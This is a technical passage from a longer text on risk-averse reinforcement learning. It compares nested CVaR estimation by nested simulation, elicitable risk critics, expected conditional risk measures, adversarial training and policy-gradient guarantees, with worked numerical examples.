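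With $m$ branches at each step, the method needs $m^T$ paths per candidate over $T$ steps. For 20 branches and 5 steps, that is $20^5$, or 3.2 million paths, so a population of 30 needs 96 million for every update. Over 10 steps, a single candidate needs about ten trillion. Even with this many paths, each average at α = 0.1 covers only two branches.

Using so few branches causes two errors in opposite directions. As in the static case, a CVaR estimated from a small sample is too high on average. But noise in the estimated values of the next states makes it too low. Suppose 20 next states are all worth 0, and their estimated values have normally distributed errors with standard deviation 1. The lowest two estimates average −1.64, so the estimated CVaR is −1.64 when the true CVaR is 0.

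*Multistage Conditional Compositional Optimization* (Şen, Hu and Kuhn, 2026) bounds the number of paths that nested sampling needs in general. For T stages and functions with kinks, such as CVaR's, the bound for an error of ε grows like $\varepsilon^{-2T}$. Multilevel Monte Carlo reduces this to $\varepsilon^{-2}$ times $\log(1/\varepsilon)^{2T-2}$. It mostly runs small trees, and occasionally runs a larger one to measure how much the answer changes when the number of branches doubles. The two trees being compared share samples, so most of their noise cancels. Leaving out constants, the bounds for an error of 0.1 over five stages are ten billion paths with plain nesting and about 79,000 with the multilevel method.

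The constants could be large for nested CVaR. The theory covers nested expectations of fixed functions, so the search has to supply a threshold for each state, as in Rockafellar and Uryasev's target form. The slope below a threshold is 1/α, and over five steps at α = 0.1 these slopes multiply to 100,000. Şen and colleagues work out the case of the entropic risk measure, with a risk aversion that can change over time, as it might for someone approaching retirement. Their gradient estimates require smooth functions, which excludes CVaR, but their value estimates don't. An evolution strategy needs only values, so it avoids this restriction.

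Nested simulation needs a simulator that can restart from a saved state, but it doesn't need access to the simulator's internals. It can't be run on a physical robot, because the robot can't return to the middle of an earlier episode.

A learned value function removes the need for a full tree. Coache and Jaimungal's 2022 method branches for only one step from each visited state and uses the learned values for everything after that. With 1,000 episodes of 5 steps and 20 branches per state, this takes 100,000 extra transitions.

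### Learning the risk with a critic

A risk critic can also learn from ordinary episodes, without branching. This requires a loss function that gives CVaR when minimised, just as squared error gives the mean.

A statistic is elicitable if some loss function has its lowest average exactly at the true value of the statistic. The mean and VaR are elicitable. CVaR is not elicitable by itself, but the pair of VaR and CVaR is, and Coache and colleagues use this to train a critic. For returns, the loss they use in their experiments can be rewritten with the single-episode CVaR score from earlier, $q = v - (v-R)_+/\alpha$. Let v be the estimate of VaR, c the estimate of CVaR and B a number above every possible return. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on the estimates, the loss is

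$$S(v, c; R) = \log(B - c) + \frac{c - q}{B - c}.$$

The loss falls as q rises, so the best v is the one with the highest average q. That is VaR, and the average of q there is CVaR. With v at VaR, the slope of the average loss with respect to c is

$$\frac{c - \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)}{(B-c)^2},$$

which is negative when c is too low and positive when it is too high. The minimum is therefore at the true CVaR.

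To learn nested CVaR, the critic replaces R with r + V(s′), where V(s′) is its own estimate for the next state. It needs only one next state per visited state, because the network combines what it learns from similar states. Coache and colleagues use one network for VaR and another for the gap between VaR and CVaR, which can't be negative. They take V(s′) from an older copy of the critic so that the target doesn't shift with every update.

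On a trading task with five decisions per episode, the method learned nearly the same policy as nested simulation in about half the training time. The two policies differed at extreme prices, probably because few training episodes reached those prices.

Training is harder on long episodes. In Zhang and Godin's hedging task with 252 daily steps, it was unstable or diverged until they shifted the values. This happens because the loss has curvature $1/(B-c)^2$ at its minimum, so it becomes 100 times flatter there if the distance between B and c grows from 10 to 100. The distance grows because risk accumulates as the calculation moves backwards. To shift the values, Zhang and Godin divide the year into blocks, train the last block first and subtract a constant from the values in each block. This shifts CVaR by the same constant and leaves the best actions unchanged.

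#### Using the critic as the fitness

A single critic trained on the episodes of all candidates can't rank them, because it gives them all the same value at the start state. The search could instead copy the critic for each candidate, train the copy on that candidate's episodes and use its value at the start state as the fitness. This multiplies the critic's training by the number of candidates.

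A method that needs less computation trains a critic for the parent policy only, with the action as an additional input. Q(s, a) is the risk value of taking action a in state s and following the parent afterwards. The search collects states from the parent's episodes and scores each candidate, without running it, by the average of Q(s, a) over those states, where a is the action the candidate would take in s. If the candidate's action is at least as good as the parent's in every state, time consistency guarantees that the candidate's nested value is at least as high as the parent's.

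However, if the policy and critic are both differentiable, an ordinary gradient method can use the same critic more efficiently than evolution can. Evolution is more useful when the policy isn't differentiable, for instance because it is a program or its weights can take only a few values.

The critic's inputs must also include the information that the remaining risk depends on. In process L, the remaining risk depends on the result of the first coin, and a critic without that result as an input can't represent the dependence.

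#### How critic errors mislead the search

Critic errors accumulate backwards from the last step to the first. Coache and colleagues prove that large enough networks can make the error as small as desired, but the bound in their proof roughly triples at every step. If each of the two networks fits its target to within e in every state, the bound after five steps is 242e. The error is in fact at most 10e, because CVaR can't change by more than the largest error in the next-state values, so each step adds at most 2e.

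That argument requires the critic to be accurate in every state, but training usually makes it accurate only on average. It may still be badly wrong in the rare, bad states that matter most to CVaR.

Selection then favours candidates whose risk the critic underestimates. If 30 equally good candidates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation e, the best-looking one appears about 2e better than it is. The search can also move steadily towards states where the critic is too optimistic, often states that were rare in its training data. The parent must therefore keep running new episodes to update the critic. A designer should check the final policy with a newly trained critic or with nested simulation from a few states, because the result can differ widely from the original critic's estimate, as it did for one of Zhang and Godin's agents.

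#### A risk measure that is easier to learn

Ruszczyński and Zhang avoid the special loss by using a one-step measure that is a mean, the expected lowest value among N randomly drawn next states. Once the next-state values are known, the lowest value in a single batch of N is an unbiased estimate of this mean, so ordinary squared error can train the critic. The simulator has to draw N next states at every step, but the episode continues from only one of them. An episode of 100 steps with N = 2 therefore takes 200 draws, whereas continuing from both states at every step would create $2^{100}$ paths.

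Their guarantee is much better when the risk measure is less cautious. The exponential growth in their bound comes from the factor $1 + c + c^2 + \dots + c^{H-1}$, where H is the number of steps and c is the largest factor by which the risk measure can multiply an outcome's weight. If the measure is 90 per cent mean and 10 per cent lowest of two, c is 1.1 and the factor over 20 steps is 57. It is about a million for the lowest of two alone and 20 for the mean.

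### Averaging one-step risks

A third approach changes the objective so that the search needs only the reward at each step. *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Time-Consistent Risk Measures* (Yu and Shen, 2023) uses expected conditional risk measures. These calculate the risk of each reward given what is known one step earlier, average that risk over everything that could have happened by then, and add up the averages.

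With CVaR as the one-step measure, the policy can output a threshold $z_t$ for the coming reward along with its action. The fitness of an episode is then

$$F = \sum_t \left[ z_t - \frac{(z_t - r_t)_+}{\alpha} \right].$$

This applies the single-episode score for static CVaR to each reward. As before, a candidate can't raise its expected fitness above the true value by choosing misleading thresholds, and converting fitness to ranks would distort it.

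This is still black-box search. A small program around the simulator can read the rewards and thresholds and give the search one number per episode. Neither the search nor the program needs the states, and the simulator doesn't have to restart mid-episode.

The same formula doesn't work directly for nested CVaR, because the shortfall must include the value of the next state. If the search used the actual remaining return instead, the threshold would give the static CVaR of that return. A critic can supply the next state's value. Ruszczyński and Zhang point out that if the policy chooses the threshold together with the action, a single next state gives an unbiased estimate.

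Yu and Shen use a weighted average of CVaR and the mean, and allow discounting. They prove that repeated updates of the exact action values converge to the optimum. In their setting, the policy chooses the threshold before it sees the state that determines the reward, so it needs the previous threshold as an input. They trained a deep Q-learning agent on two small tasks, with 10 and 7 states, and found that the risk-averse version reduced the variance of the results.

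In the two-reward task at α = 0.5, "always safe" scores 2, "always risky" scores −4, and gambling after only one of the two first rewards scores −1, whichever reward it is. The search therefore learns to play safe in both states. This measure averages over every state the episode might reach, so it distinguishes "always safe" from "risky only after a 10", which nested CVaR at the start does not.

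#### What protection is lost

The measure treats each reward separately, so it leaves out uncertainty that is resolved at one step but affects the reward at a later one. In process E, the first step determines the outcome and the reward comes at the second. Nothing is uncertain by then, so the measure gives 7.5, the mean, whereas nested CVaR gives 5.

This makes the timing of penalties crucial. For the delivery with a 0.001 chance of a fall at each of 100 steps and a penalty of 20, the measure at α = 0.1 gives −19.0 if the robot receives the penalty when it falls. This is the same as static CVaR and more cautious than nested CVaR's −12.7. If the robot receives the penalty at the end of the 100 steps, the measure gives only −2.1, close to the mean of −1.9. A designer who uses this measure should apply each penalty at the step where the harm becomes unavoidable.

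The measure can also penalise risks that cancel out. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the agent receives 10 now and nothing later, or nothing now and 10 later, so the return is always 10. But at α = 0.5, the CVaR of the first reward is 0 and the average of the second is 5, so the measure gives 5. At the start, it therefore ranks a certain return of 9 above the coin flip, although the flip is worth 10 afterwards whichever way the coin lands.

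This reversal breaks time consistency as defined earlier. Yu and Shen prove time consistency for assessments that count the latest reward but still average over the state the agent has just reached. An operator who knows the current state can therefore see a reversal.

When rewards at different steps are independent, the measure equals nested CVaR and depends on the control frequency in the same way. It suits tasks where harm immediately lowers the reward and later rewards don't compensate for it.

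### Training against an adversary

The search can also train the adversary behind nested CVaR, with its limit of 1/α at each transition, and maximise the ordinary mean return against it:

1. Hold the policy fixed and train the adversary to lower the mean return without exceeding the limit at any step.
2. Hold the adversary fixed, run each candidate for an episode in the altered simulator and use its return as the fitness.
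3. Update the policy as usual, and repeat.

The adversary can be another network trained by an evolution strategy, with the sign of the fitness reversed. It needs the state as input and must be able to change the probabilities of the simulator's random events.

Some simulators produce a random next state but don't output its probability. With such a simulator, the program can draw N possible next states and let the adversary choose which one happens. Against the best adversary, the mean return equals the nested version of Ruszczyński and Zhang's measure. With N = 2, this mean is 5.6 for process E and 4.4 for process L, so the returns now distinguish the two processes. The policy's part of the search uses only returns, but from a simulator the designer has modified.

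Candidates don't need separate adversaries if the perturbations are small. *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (Tamar, Chow and colleagues, 2015) derives a gradient for nested versions of coherent risk measures. Coherent measures include CVaR, and each is a worst-case mean over some set of altered probabilities. The gradient formula uses the worst-case probabilities for the current policy. An evolution strategy can likewise keep the parent's adversary while it compares nearby candidates. This can fail when two very different attacks are equally harmful, because a small change to the policy may then change which is worse.

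A weak adversary makes a policy look safer than it is, because the mean return against any permitted adversary is at least the nested value. Poor thresholds in the previous method instead make the score too low. With a weak adversary, a search can favour policies whose weaknesses the adversary has not yet learned to attack. Keeping some older adversaries in training makes the policy less likely to forget how to handle them. Before deployment, the designer should freeze the policy and train a new adversary against it from scratch.

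A strong adversary also limits the states in which the policy trains. In the two-reward task at α = 0.5, it always makes the first reward 0, so the policy never learns what to do after a first reward of 10. One remedy is to run the ordinary simulator for a random number of steps before the adversary takes over, so that the policy trains in more states. Because nested CVaR is time-consistent, some policy is best in every state, so the remedy doesn't change which policy the search should find.

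### What policy gradients can guarantee

Tamar and colleagues give methods for both static and nested measures. For a static measure, they need sampled outcomes and the derivatives of their log-probabilities. For a nested measure, they train a critic, use it to find the worst-case transition probabilities, run an episode under those probabilities and draw several next states at each state the episode visits. The nested method requires almost as much access as the critic and adversary methods combined, plus a policy with differentiable action probabilities. Their numerical example is a single choice between three assets, so it doesn't test the nested algorithm.

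They aim only for a local optimum, and a policy with zero gradient can be far from the best one. For example, suppose action A leads to a state worth 10, action B leads to a state worth 0, and the policy chooses A with probability p. Tamar and colleagues' definition counts the policy's randomness as part of the risk, so at α = 0.5 the nested value is 0 for every p up to one half, and 10(2p − 1) above that. A policy that starts at p = 0.3 therefore gets no gradient, although always choosing A would be worth 10.

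This is the tail barrier from the guarded maze, but here the policy's own randomness causes it. Deng and colleagues' definition avoids it by averaging the risk values of the actions, which gives 10p. An evolution strategy with deterministic candidates also avoids it, as long as some candidates choose A.

Coache and colleagues also count the policy's randomness as risk, so their method can stall in the same place. Their policy update also ignores how changing the policy affects the values of later states, so it weights states by how often ordinary episodes visit them rather than by their worst-case probabilities. The update therefore differs from the exact gradient of the nested value at the start, but it does train the policy in states that the worst case never reaches.

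Gradient methods for static CVaR are also guaranteed only to converge to points where the gradient is zero. The method in *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Yu, Xiao and Ying, 2024) learns the whole distribution of the cost as probabilities on a fixed set of values. It provably reaches a nearly stationary point of this approximate problem in finite time, even when the estimated distribution is somewhat inaccurate. In a gridworld with a cliff, it found the best policy with far fewer samples than a gradient method that estimates the tail from sampled episodes.

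Value-based methods have stronger guarantees. Ruszczyński and Zhang bound how far their method falls short of the best policy, not just of a local optimum, if a known set of features describes the rewards and risks exactly. They also propose a version that needs less computation because it recalculates most of the best actions only occasionally. In a risk-neutral test with eight steps, this version performed about as well as the full method in half the training time. An evolution strategy for a deep network has no comparable guarantee under any of the four methods, because the smoothed objective it optimises can itself have local optima.
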